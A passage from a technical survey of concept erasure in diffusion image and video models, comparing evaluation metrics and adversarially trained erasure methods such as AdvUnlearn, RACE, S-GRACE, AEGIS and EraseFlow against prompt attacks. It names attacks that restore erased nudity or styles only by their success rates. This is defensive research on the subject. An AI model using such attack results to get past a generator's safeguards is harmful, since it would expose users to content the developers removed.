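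Saha and colleagues (middle row) write that their FID measures the shift from the unedited model, but they report a score of 14.23 for the unedited model itself. Identical sets of pictures would score 0, so the reference pictures were either generated by the unedited model from different random seeds or were photographs.

The safest comparison is between an edited model and the unedited one in the same paper. On that basis, AdvUnlearn raised FID by 2.64 in its developers' tests and by 1.59 in Saha's. Comparisons within a single paper still require some care, because FID can vary with the number of images. With the same settings, Farashah and colleagues' method, TEA, scored 13.96 on 5,000 images and 46.50 on 1,000.

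### Matching the prompt and matching the original

The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which developers trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100:

$$\text{CLIP score} = 100 \times \frac{v_{\text{image}} \cdot v_{\text{text}}}{\|v_{\text{image}}\|\,\|v_{\text{text}}\|}$$

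CLIP score is much less sensitive to sample size than FID. In *Differential Vector Erasure*'s tests, the unedited model scored 30.85 on 480 images and 30.87 on 10,000.

In practice the scores fall in a narrow range, so small differences can matter. In tests by Farashah and colleagues, the unedited model scored 31.45, while SalUn, which had the worst FID (36.44) of the eleven erasure methods they compared, still scored 28.80.

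The CLIP score can also miss errors in how the parts of a picture relate to each other. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that text encoders often treat a prompt as a bag of words, largely ignoring word order. If a user asks for a man chasing a dog, a picture of a dog chasing a man might therefore score nearly as well as a correct one.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two pictures are. The tester gives the original and edited models the same prompt and starting noise, then runs the two resulting pictures through a pretrained image network. LPIPS is a weighted sum of the differences between the network's internal activations for the two pictures. A score of 0 means no measured difference between them.

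LPIPS can detect changes that barely affect FID. In Saha's tests, erasing nudity with the Ablating Concepts (CA) method moved FID only from 14.23 to 14.24, but the average LPIPS was 0.12. The individual images had changed, although the set as a whole looked about as realistic as before. The two measures can also rank methods differently. AdvUnlearn had a better FID than STEREO (15.82 against 16.71) but a worse LPIPS (0.29 against 0.23) and a worse CLIP score.

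These results are for nudity. The paper's tables for other concepts need more caution, because some are probably mislabeled. For all eight earlier methods that appear in both tables, the results for erasing Monet's style are identical to those for erasing Van Gogh's on every measure the tables share. The results for parachutes and garbage trucks match in the same way.

LPIPS doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. When testing the erasure of artistic styles, Farashah and colleagues partly address this by measuring LPIPS on prompts that name the erased artist, where change is desirable, and subtracting the LPIPS on prompts that name other artists. For Van Gogh, TEA scored 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22 and UCE scored 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. These results are nearly equal, so the difference alone doesn't show that TEA changed the Van Gogh pictures more than UCE did, but also changed the other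 artists' pictures more.

### Neighbours and controls

A more direct way to find out whether donkeys have survived is to ask for donkeys. Wang and colleagues do this with two groups of prompts. Neighbour preservation (NP) is the accuracy with which a classifier recognises the intended concept in pictures of related things, such as donkeys when the erased concept is "horse". Control preservation (CP) is the same measure for unrelated things. The unedited model scores 100 on both, and the difference shows whether the damage is concentrated near the erased concept:

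$$\text{DamageGap} = \text{CP} - \text{NP}$$

If CP is 95 and NP is 60, the gap is 35 and the edit has mostly harmed neighbours. If both are 60, the gap is zero because the edit has harmed controls and neighbours equally. The gap is therefore useful only alongside the two scores. In the paper's comparison of thirteen methods, ESD averaged 97.0 on controls and 80.6 on neighbours. An average over general prompts would largely hide the loss on neighbours.

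For each erased concept, the team generated around 200 pictures per group of prompts, using the same random seeds for the original and edited models. A version of CLIP then assigned each picture to one of 65 concepts. It gave the intended label to only about 70% of the original model's pictures of neighbours and controls, so it is important to compare the edited model's score with the original's.

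The result also depends on what counts as a neighbour. Wang and colleagues started with ten plausible candidates for each concept and kept those that produced similar activations in the original model, using the 25th percentile of distances between the concepts as the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from the 10th percentile to the 50th would increase the number of neighbours for "horse" from three to nine.

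Some of the neighbours should arguably be removed along with the target. The list for "horse" includes "foal" and "mare", and the list for "dog" includes "puppy" and "labrador". A developer who wants to remove dogs would presumably want labradors gone too, but losing them counts as damage under NP. Donkeys are a better test when the target is "horse", as are palaces when it is "castle". NP is most informative when the developer has decided in advance which concepts should remain.

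Other papers also test related concepts separately. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) generates 25 pictures for each concept in the same domain as the erased one, and one picture for each of 5,000 COCO captions. For each set, it reports the distance between the edited and original models' pictures using CMMD, an alternative to FID that uses CLIP features. This makes clear which pictures serve as the reference and prevents the larger COCO set from hiding damage to related concepts, but it still counts harmless changes as damage.

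Saha and colleagues measured CLIP score and LPIPS on about 40,000 concepts per erased target, nearly everything in the text encoder's vocabulary that their method had not marked for erasure. Such a large set is good for finding widespread damage, but an average over it has the same weakness as FID, because losing a few concepts close to the erased one would barely change the result.

### BEUS, a combined score

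Since a method can get an excellent quality score by hardly editing the model, Saha and colleagues proposed a Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS) that combines quality with robustness. It first converts ASR, in per cent, and FID to scales on which 1 is best, and then takes their harmonic mean:

$$a = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR}}{100}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+\ln(1+\text{FID})}, \qquad \text{BEUS} = \frac{2af}{a+f}$$

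A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. In the nudity tests, UCE had a better FID than AdvUnlearn, 14.55 against 15.82, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against UCE 70.86% of the time, compared with 5.42% for AdvUnlearn. The harmonic mean is 0.28 for UCE and 0.41 for AdvUnlearn, which reverses their ranking by FID alone.

The scale is hard to interpret. At the unedited model's FID of 14.23, $f$ is only 0.27, so a perfect edit that stopped every attack and left FID unchanged would score 0.42 out of a possible 1. Doubling the FID would reduce this score to 0.37, and so would letting 40% of attacks succeed. It is not clear why these two failures should count equally, and a company worried about nudity would probably consider the successful attacks worse.

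Like FID, BEUS can miss the loss of a single concept. Saha and colleagues show tow trucks disappearing when a method erases garbage trucks, which would hardly affect the score. It also isn't entirely clear how they calculated BEUS. The main text uses only FID for quality, but the supplement describes a combination of FID, CLIP score, LPIPS and KID (another distance between collections of images) without giving the weights.

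### Measuring video

FVD, the Fréchet video distance, applies the FID formula to features from a network that processes whole clips, so the features can reflect movement as well as appearance. Like FID, it is insensitive to rare failures and needs large samples, which take far more compute to generate for video. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*, needed about three minutes to generate one clip with CogVideoX on an H100 graphics processor. At that speed, 10,000 clips would take about three weeks. Researchers who use a few hundred clips instead risk the kind of error that 480 images produced for FID.

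VBench is a benchmark that scores aspects of a video separately. Chen and Feng use five of its dimensions: subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and imaging quality. The two consistency scores are higher when frames resemble each other, and the motion smoothness score is lower when movement is jerky, so a nearly still video does well on all three.

In Chen and Feng's tests, the unedited CogVideoX averaged 0.834 across the five dimensions. Its three scores for consistency and smoothness were 0.962, 0.957 and 0.988. If an edit froze every clip into a still picture of the same visual quality, these three would rise to about 1 and the average to 0.853, so the model would appear to have improved even though it no longer produced motion. VBench also has a dimension for the amount of motion, called dynamic degree, but Chen and Feng do not include it.

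An evaluation framework published in July 2026 includes several checks that FID and FVD lack. It samples 16 frames from each clip and counts the erasure as a failure if a classifier finds the target concept in at least four of them. To catch brief reappearances, it also reports the share of all frames that contain the concept and the share of clips where it appears even once.

To measure what else has changed, the framework pairs each edited clip with the original model's clip for the same prompt. An object detector lists the kinds of object in each pair of frames. If $B$ is the set from the original frame and $U$ the set from the edited one,

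$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|B \cap U|}{|B \cup U|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap U|}{|B|}$$

If the original frame has a person, a dog and a bench, and the edited one has a person, a bench and a car, recall is 2/3 because one of the three original objects is missing. Overlap is 2/4 because it also counts the new car as a change. The framework also calculates LPIPS for each pair of frames and compares how well the two clips match the prompt with the target concept's name removed.

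The experiments use prompts that ask for the erased concept, so they measure what a user loses from the rest of the scene, not quality on clean inputs. Removing the concept has to change the clip, so a low LPIPS can mean either that the rest of the scene was preserved or that the concept wasn't removed. Refusal Vector had the lowest average LPIPS of the three methods tested on all five concepts, 0.460, but the target concept was still present in 69.8% of its frames. It also ran on a different video model, so the comparison isn't controlled.

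The most revealing check for nudity removal measures how many of the original frames that showed a person still show one after the edit. T2VUnlearning, by Ye and colleagues, passed the nudity test on 88% of clips but kept a person in only 33.4% of those frames. Chen and Feng's own method, SIRUS, passed on 80% of clips and kept a person in 78.5% of the frames. On prompts reworded to get around safeguards, T2VUnlearning kept a person in just 9.5% of the frames, but its CLIP score for how well clips matched the rest of the prompt was still 97.9% of the original model's.

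## Adversarial training applied to concept erasure

Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training began as a remedy for this. Developers search for such changes while training the classifier and teach it to label the altered photographs correctly. This makes the classifier harder to fool but usually less accurate on unaltered photographs. Later work reduced this loss. The TRADES method explicitly balances accuracy against robustness, and adding unlabelled pictures to the training improved both. When Zhang and colleagues applied adversarial training to concept erasure, they encountered the same kind of loss and also used extra data to limit it.

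### The two-level problem

For a generator, the attacker changes the prompt instead of the picture, and the defender wants the concept to stay erased. Write $\epsilon^*$ for the original model's noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta$ for the edited model's, and $c$ for the concept's name. An inner step looks for the input near $c$ that best restores the concept in the current model:

$$c_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c') - \epsilon^*(x_t, c)\|^2$$

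This is the input for which the edited model behaves most like the original model did when asked for the concept. An outer step then updates the weights against it:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}})$$

Here $L_{\text{erase}}$ is the ESD loss, applied to the adversarial input instead of the concept's name. The two steps alternate because each update to the model changes which input works best against it.

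Suppose the original model predicts 0.5 for "nudity" and the ESD target is −0.1. After some training, the edited model outputs −0.1 for that word, so plain ESD has nothing left to correct. The inner step then finds another input that still makes the model output 0.45, close to the original 0.5. If the target for that input is also −0.1, the squared error is 0.55² ≈ 0.30, which the outer step trains the model to reduce.

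In classic adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Zhang and colleagues gave each side its own objective, which makes training a bi-level optimisation problem. The attacker's objective is to match the original model's behaviour, while the defender's is to match the ESD target.

### How AdvUnlearn came together

Zhang and colleagues developed AdvUnlearn through a series of changes and tested most of them by erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rates (ASR) below are for UnlearnDiffAtk.

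| Version | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same with a retain term | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Plain ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| AdvUnlearn with a one-step attack | Text encoder | 28.87% | 19.92 |

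Adding only the inner step to ESD cut the attack success rate by 30 percentage points but raised FID by 8.3. Zhang and colleagues think FID rose because the ESD loss specifies only what the model should forget. This does limited harm when the training concerns a single word. In adversarial training, however, the updates target a changing set of inputs, and nothing in the loss preserves the model's other behavior.

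They therefore added a second term to the outer step:

$$L = L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, r) - \epsilon^*(x_t, r)\|^2$$

Here $r$ is a prompt from the retain set, a list of prompts on which the edited model should keep behaving like the original. The new term is zero if the two models make the same predictions on these prompts, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. It needs no photographs because its targets are the original model's predictions. The retain set had 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", and each update used five chosen at random.

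The retain term lowered FID to 19.88, reversing about four fifths of the rise that adversarial training had caused, but it also lost 21 of the 30 points of robustness gained. At this stage adversarial training did not look worthwhile, because the ASR was only 8 points lower than for plain ESD and the images were somewhat worse.

Zhang and colleagues next trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser. The text encoder has fewer parameters, so it converges faster, and a trained one might also work in other generators. Plain ESD on the text encoder stopped nearly all attacks but badly degraded the images. Every prompt passes through the text encoder, so an edit there can affect all of them. The retain term limits this damage. With the retain term and adversarial training, the ASR was 21.13% and the FID was 19.34, both better than the same procedure achieved on the denoiser.

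FID understates the loss of quality, however. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score was 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the unedited model and 0.302 for ESD (cosine similarities, without the usual factor of 100). AdvUnlearn's images were about as realistic as those from the adversarially trained denoiser, but they matched their prompts less well than ESD's did. The weaker match is plausibly a side effect of editing the part of the model that encodes prompts.

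Some methods without adversarial training had a lower ASR for nudity, but their images were much worse. SalUn, which edits the weights most relevant to a concept, reached 11.27% with an FID of 33.62. EraseDiff reached 2.11% with an FID of 233.31, and it produced similar images regardless of the prompt.

The last row of the table shows the effect of cutting the inner search from 30 steps to one, which reduces the time per update to less than a sixth. ASR rose by almost 8 points, and FID got slightly worse. This suggests that robustness and quality don't trade off at a fixed rate, because training against a weaker attacker should then have improved the images.

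### Choosing what to retain

When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score improved from 0.282 to 0.300, but the ASR rose from 13.18% to 36.63%. They used 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

The choice of prompts made an even larger difference. Zhang and colleagues compared four retain sets of equal size, with object names from two image collections, ImageNet and COCO. For two of the sets they had a large language model remove prompts that might lead to nudity:

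| Source of object names | Filtered | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

Filtering the retain set matters because the retain term trains the edited model to copy the original. A prompt that emphasises attractive clothing may not mention nudity, but the original model can still generate a partly undressed person from it. If this prompt is in the retain set, the retain term restores some of the nudity that the erasure term removes. Filtering is easier for an object such as a church, because the filter only has to catch the name and its synonyms.

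The better retain set barely worsened FID, which rose by only 0.25 between the first row and the last while the ASR fell by 30 points. But the CLIP score fell along with the ASR in every row, so the extra robustness still seems to have made pictures match their prompts less well.

### Styles and objects

For other concepts, AdvUnlearn was both more robust than ESD and less damaging:

| Erased concept | ESD: ASR | ESD: FID | AdvUnlearn: ASR | AdvUnlearn: FID |
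|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 18.71 | 2% | 16.96 |
| Tench | 48% | 18.12 | 4% | 17.26 |
| Church | 60% | 20.95 | 6% | 18.06 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 24.81 | 8% | 17.92 |
| Parachute | 58% | 21.40 | 14% | 17.78 |
| Nudity | 73.24% | 18.18 | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The model with Van Gogh's style erased had an FID of 16.96 and a CLIP score of 0.308, compared with 16.70 and 0.311 for the unedited model. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness always reduces quality by the same amount. The comparison with ESD slightly favors adversarial training, because ESD has no retain term, which presumably accounts for some of AdvUnlearn's advantage in FID.

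Zhang and colleagues suggest that nudity is harder to erase because it is a global concept, meaning it can appear in a picture whether or not the prompt mentions it. Their tests on the text encoder's layers support this explanation. Training only the first layer gave satisfactory robustness for styles and objects, but nudity required training more than the early layers. Robustness to nudity prompts improved as they trained more of the encoder, with a slight loss of image quality. Changing more of the network creates more opportunities to disturb the model's other outputs.

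### RACE

Kim, Min and Yang's *R.A.C.E* (2024) applied adversarial training to the denoiser without a retain set. Their method, RACE, relies on a diffusion model's ability to act as a classifier. The model predicts the noise in a noisy picture under different labels, and the label that gives the best prediction is a guess at what the picture shows. This works reasonably well even at a single noise level. RACE therefore runs the inner search at one randomly chosen noise level for each update, which reduces the compute enough to repeat the search throughout training.

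The search finds a small change $\delta$ to the vectors that represent the concept's name. The outer step then minimises

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c + \delta) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ is the usual ESD target for the unaltered name $c$. Over many updates, this teaches the model to treat everything in a small neighbourhood of the name as it treats the name itself. Keeping the target fixed in this way turned out to be important. When Kim and colleagues substituted the altered input directly into the ESD loss, FID was 33.12 instead of 25.16, and the model also produced nudity more often on ordinary test prompts (8% compared with 5%).

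They tested RACE on seven concepts with UnlearnDiffAtk, and measured FID on 5,000 images:

| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Golf ball | 16% | 6% | 20.64 | 25.38 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Parachute | 60% | 38% | 19.72 | 26.42 |
| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
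| Illegal activity | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |

The nudity result is close to what Zhang and colleagues found when they added adversarial training to ESD without a retain term (43.48%, with an FID of 26.48). Both teams used the same basic method and saw a similar, rather large loss of image quality.

Erasing Van Gogh's style again had little effect on image quality, but erasing objects did more damage. Erasing parachutes raised FID by 6.7, slightly more than erasing nudity did. Kim and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the smaller effect of erasing style. Following ESD's guidelines, they erased style mainly by changing the cross-attention layers and everything else by changing other layers, which have more general functions. Concepts may also overlap inside the model, so that erasing one more aggressively disrupts related ones.

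AdvUnlearn trained the text encoder for every concept, and erasing Van Gogh's style still reduced image quality the least, so the choice of layers can't explain its results. The retain set may explain why AdvUnlearn could erase objects with little loss of quality and RACE could not. Throughout training, AdvUnlearn uses this set to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's on prompts that name other objects, which RACE does not do. In RACE's tests, a classifier's accuracy on other objects fell from 57% with ESD to 41% with RACE when the erased object was a parachute, and from 57% to 53% when it was a church.

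Kim and colleagues tried one change to improve image quality and another to improve robustness when erasing nudity, but neither seems worth its drawbacks. Penalising changes to the weights reduced FID by only 0.74, to 24.42, and raised the ASR from 47% to 62%. Erasing three related words as well as "nudity" raised FID to 30.97 and lowered the ASR by only one percentage point, although it lowered the ASR of the P4D attack from 49% to 42%.

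### STEREO

STEREO (2025), which searches for adversarial prompts and then trains the model further to resist them, seems to withstand learned vectors better than RACE. *SuMa* (2025), which introduces another erasure method, found RACE but not STEREO vulnerable to the CCE attack, though STEREO's images were worse. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* reports that STEREO is also worse than less robust methods at preserving concepts it was not meant to erase.

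How well STEREO resists adversarial prompts is less clear. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, both tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Test of STEREO | Yin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 30.99% | 14.08% |
| Nudity, P4D | 29.58% | 45.77% |
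| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | 0% | 30% |
| Van Gogh, P4D | 0% | 48% |
| Rise in FID, nudity | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| Rise in FID, Van Gogh | 2.14 | 3.72 |

The two teams agree that erasing nudity with STEREO raises FID by about 1.6, but they disagree about almost everything else. With Van Gogh erased, one team found that the model resisted all of these attacks, while the other found that it failed up to half the time. Both teams were comparing STEREO with their own method, and a difference in how they trained it might explain the gap. It would be unwise to rank STEREO against other methods using either team's numbers alone.

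### S-GRACE

Yin and colleagues argue that earlier methods are weak because of their inner step, whose objective is an average over many noise levels and random noise draws. Calculating that average properly at every step would take too long, so AdvUnlearn uses one fresh sample per step and RACE uses a single sample for the whole search. To test whether this matters, the team searched for inputs that would restore a concept in three models from which ESD had only partly erased it, then measured how well the resulting pictures matched the concept. The average CLIP score was 26.22 with 100 samples, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one. Using few samples therefore trains a model against weaker attacks than a patient attacker would use.

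S-GRACE keeps the single sample but adds a term to the inner objective that rewards inputs the original text encoder treats as close in meaning to the concept's name. This raised the average from 23.79 to 24.73, nearly as good as using ten samples.

The outer step trains the text encoder directly, without running the denoiser, so erasing a concept takes only about four minutes. Let $T$ be the original text encoder, $T_\theta$ the edited one, and $\text{sim}$ the cosine similarity between two sets of features. For one adversarial input $c_{\text{adv}}$ and one anchor prompt $r$, the loss is

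$$\big[1 + \text{sim}(T(c), T_\theta(c_{\text{adv}}))\big] + \alpha\big[1 - \text{sim}(T(c_{\text{adv}}), T_\theta(c_{\text{adv}}))\big] + \beta\,\|T(r) - T_\theta(r)\|^2$$

The first bracket pushes the adversarial input away from the concept's original meaning. The second keeps the input fairly close to its own original meaning, so that the result stays sensible. The last term serves the same purpose as AdvUnlearn's retain term. The team got this term's anchor prompts by asking GPT-4 for things that often appear alongside the concept but are unrelated to it.

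The following results are for nudity and come from Yin and colleagues, who took some of the attack success rates from earlier papers that used the same set-up.

| Method | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 14.05 | 31.34 |
| ESD | 80.00% | 14.36 | 30.12 |
| RACE | 47.00% | 16.05 | 29.42 |
| STEREO | 30.99% | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 15.04 | 29.30 |
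| S-GRACE | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 |

S-GRACE was more robust than AdvUnlearn here and caused no more damage. With Van Gogh's style erased, no attack succeeded, and FID was 13.87, slightly better than the unedited model's. On objects (churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench), S-GRACE had a lower ASR than AdvUnlearn (0% to 4%, compared with 2% to 14%), but AdvUnlearn had a better FID and CLIP score every time. S-GRACE's FID was up to 1.2 points worse, although Yin and colleagues write that it did not compromise image quality on objects.

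Broader categories remain difficult to erase, with an ASR of 37.62% for violence and 73.47% for illegal activity, although both were lower than RACE's. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the more complex meaning of these concepts, which is plausible since pictures of illegal activity have little in common visually. Part of the difference between the nudity and style results may also come from how success is measured. An attack on nudity succeeds if the detector finds any exposed body part, whereas an attack on Van Gogh's style succeeds only if a classifier ranks him first among the possible painters.

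The team also removed or changed parts of S-GRACE and measured the effect on nudity:

| Version | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
| No similarity term in the inner step | 73.94% | 13.36 | 31.23 |
| Similarity term five times as strong | 37.32% | 11.98 | 30.97 |
| No second bracket ($\alpha = 0$) | 0% | 91.12 | 16.04 |
| No anchor prompts ($\beta = 0$) | 0% | 87.27 | 16.70 |
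| Anchor prompts from Llama 3 | 23.94% | 15.26 | 29.37 |

Without either of the two terms that preserve meaning, the model stopped every attack because it could no longer generate coherent images. The version with a stronger similarity term beat ESD on all three measures. Changing the source of the anchor prompts nearly doubled the attack success rate with little effect on quality. The choice of retain set had a similar effect for AdvUnlearn. The CCE attack, which uses learned vectors, still gets past S-GRACE.

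### AEGIS

While S-GRACE improves the input that the model trains against, AEGIS also changes the target that it trains towards. Li and colleagues first compared the original model's noise predictions for "nudity" and four related words. The prediction for "naked" was close to that for "nudity", but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were much further away. Erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the model's responses to "nudity" and "naked" considerably but its responses to the other three words only a little, leaving associations that an adversarial prompt can exploit.

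ESD's target subtracts the difference that the concept's name makes to the original model's prediction. AEGIS subtracts the difference that a learned input $c'$ makes:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,[\epsilon^*_{c'} - \epsilon^*_\varnothing]$$

It chooses $c'$ so that the original model's response to $c'$ is close to both the original model's response and the edited model's current response to the concept's name. Li and colleagues think that such an input lies near the centre of the family of related words, so that moving away from it erases all of them. This is a hypothesis about the model's internal geometry, but the change in target on its own lowered ESD's ASR from 76.05% to 26.06%. Adding it to the version of AdvUnlearn that trains the denoiser lowered the ASR from 64.79% to 5.63%.

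AEGIS has no retain set. It tries to keep the weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, using the penalty $\frac{1}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$. A fixed penalty would often work against the erasure, so AEGIS applies it only when the two goals conflict. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$ the gradient of the penalty. If the two point in broadly opposite directions, the training program uses

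$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

and otherwise it uses $g_e$ alone. Take a model with just two weights, where $g_r = (1, 0)$ because the first weight has already moved by 1, and let $g_e = (-3, 4)$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so following $g_e$ would push the first weight even further from its original value. The inner product is −3, and with $\omega = 1$ the formula gives $(-3, 4) + 3 \times (1, 0) = (0, 4)$. The update now leaves the first weight where it is and makes the whole change in the second, which hasn't moved yet. The factor $\omega$ starts at 0 and grows during training, so the model can erase freely at first.

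With nudity erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS had an ASR of 8.45% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 12.06% under P4D. FID was 17.43, only 0.73 above the unedited model. A breakdown of the method shows where these gains came from:

| Version | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| Without the learned target | 52.11% | 17.54 | 0.305 |
| With a COCO retain set instead of the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
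| Without the gradient correction | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| With $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |

The learned target lowered the attack success rate by 44 points without reducing quality on either measure. This is probably the best evidence so far that a large gain in robustness doesn't have to make ordinary images worse. The gradient correction improved both robustness and quality, which suggests that some of the damage in earlier methods came from conflict between two terms of the training loss.

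AEGIS's lead over AdvUnlearn is smaller than Li and colleagues make it look, because they compare it with the weaker version of AdvUnlearn, the one that trains the denoiser. They do this so that all the methods in the comparison edit the same part of the model. But their figures for nudity combine that version's ASR (64.79%) with the FID of the text-encoder version (19.34). Against the results that Zhang and colleagues published for the text-encoder version, AEGIS is better on nudity and worse on the other two concepts:

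| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn: ASR | AdvUnlearn: FID | AEGIS: ASR | AEGIS: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 19.34 | 8.45% | 17.43 |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 16.96 | 12% | 17.25 |
| Church | 6% | 18.06 | 6% | 19.06 |

These figures come from separate papers, though both report an FID of 16.70 for the unedited model. With AEGIS, erasing nudity reduced image quality much less than erasing churches, which raised FID by 2.36. The order of difficulty suggested by AdvUnlearn's results therefore depends partly on the method used.

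AEGIS was less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data. Attacks succeeded 26.76% of the time for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 16% for churches, but FID rose by less than 1 in each case.

### Combining EraseFlow with AdvUnlearn

Among these methods, AdvUnlearn combined with EraseFlow, a method from Kusumba and colleagues, has the lowest ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk. EraseFlow doesn't use adversarial training but trains the denoiser to respond to an unsafe prompt as if it were a safe one, over the whole path from noise to picture instead of one noise level at a time.

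Training starts by generating a picture from a safe anchor prompt $c^*$, such as "fully dressed", and recording every intermediate state $x_T, \dots, x_0$. The loss then concerns how likely the model would be to follow the same path if the prompt were "nudity", written $c$:

$$\Big(\log Z + \sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t, c) - \log\beta - \sum_{t}\log q(x_t\,|\,x_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of each denoising step, $q$ is the probability of the corresponding noising step, $Z$ is a single learned number, and $\beta$ is a constant reward for following the safe path. The formula comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce outcomes with probabilities proportional to a reward. A constant reward removes the need for a separate model to score each picture.

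Kusumba and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero and the original model satisfies a matching condition, the edited model's pictures for $c$ have the same distribution as the original model's for $c^*$. They conclude that the concept is completely erased. But the proof covers only the prompt $c$, so it has the same gap as ESD's objective. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against EraseFlow 33.89% of the time.

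EraseFlow's failure rate depends heavily on the choice of anchor. On ordinary prompts from the I2P benchmark, it was 2.80% with "fully dressed" as the anchor, 9.80% with an empty prompt and 44.36% with "a mountain view". EraseFlow also works poorly on long lists of concepts. The measured rate at which erased celebrities still appeared rose from 1.40% when one was erased to 65.60% when 100 were.

EraseFlow edits the denoiser and AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, so it is possible to put the two edited parts together in one model. The first attempt erased nudity well but matched prompts slightly less closely. Kusumba and colleagues then trained the text encoder a little more with AdvUnlearn's loss, giving erasure and retention equal weight. Their results for nudity were:

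| Model | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 18.92 | 26.38 |
| EraseFlow | 33.89% | 17.93 | 25.67 |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.94% | 21.64 | 24.83 |
| Both | 1.42% | 22.16 | 24.97 |

If the two defences failed independently, about 6% of attacks (0.34 × 0.17), or roughly eight out of 142, would get past both, but only two did. The difference is too small to say much about how the defences interact, but they clearly don't share most of their weak points.

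The combined model kept about as much quality as AdvUnlearn alone, with a slightly worse FID and a slightly better CLIP score. Compared with the unedited model, its FID was 3.24 higher and its CLIP score 1.41 lower. It did not keep EraseFlow's better image quality, as one would expect if most of the damage came from the text encoder. Someone who already uses AdvUnlearn could therefore add EraseFlow with almost no loss of quality, while someone who uses EraseFlow alone would lose noticeable quality in exchange for the extra protection.

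The benefit did not extend to artistic styles. Kusumba and colleagues measured how closely pictures from adversarial prompts resembled the erased styles of Van Gogh and Caravaggio (lower is better). The combined model scored 47.84 and AdvUnlearn alone scored 47.29. Kusumba and colleagues did not test the combination against learned vectors, the attack that succeeded most often against AdvUnlearn in its developers' tests.

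## Robust erasure without training against optimised attacks

AdvUnlearn and similar methods spend much of their training searching for inputs that defeat the current model. Several other methods skip this search and do about as well on the usual lists of adversarial prompts. Farashah and colleagues developed one of them, Text Encoder Alignment (TEA). The idea is that if the text encoder gives a request for nudity the same representation as a harmless request, the denoiser will respond to both the same way.

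### Text Encoder Alignment

Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts for images containing nudity. For each one, the model also wrote five harmless prompts, called anchors, with a similar subject and setting, which gave 250 pairs. For example, a prompt for a nude ballet dancer is paired with one for a ballet dancer stretching in a leotard.

The text encoder produces roughly one vector per word. A second network, the discriminator, looks at one vector $h$ at a time and estimates the probability $D(h)$ that it came from a concept prompt. The two networks take turns. First the discriminator learns to separate concept vectors from anchor vectors, and then the encoder changes so that the discriminator mistakes concept vectors for anchor vectors. The encoder's loss for this step is

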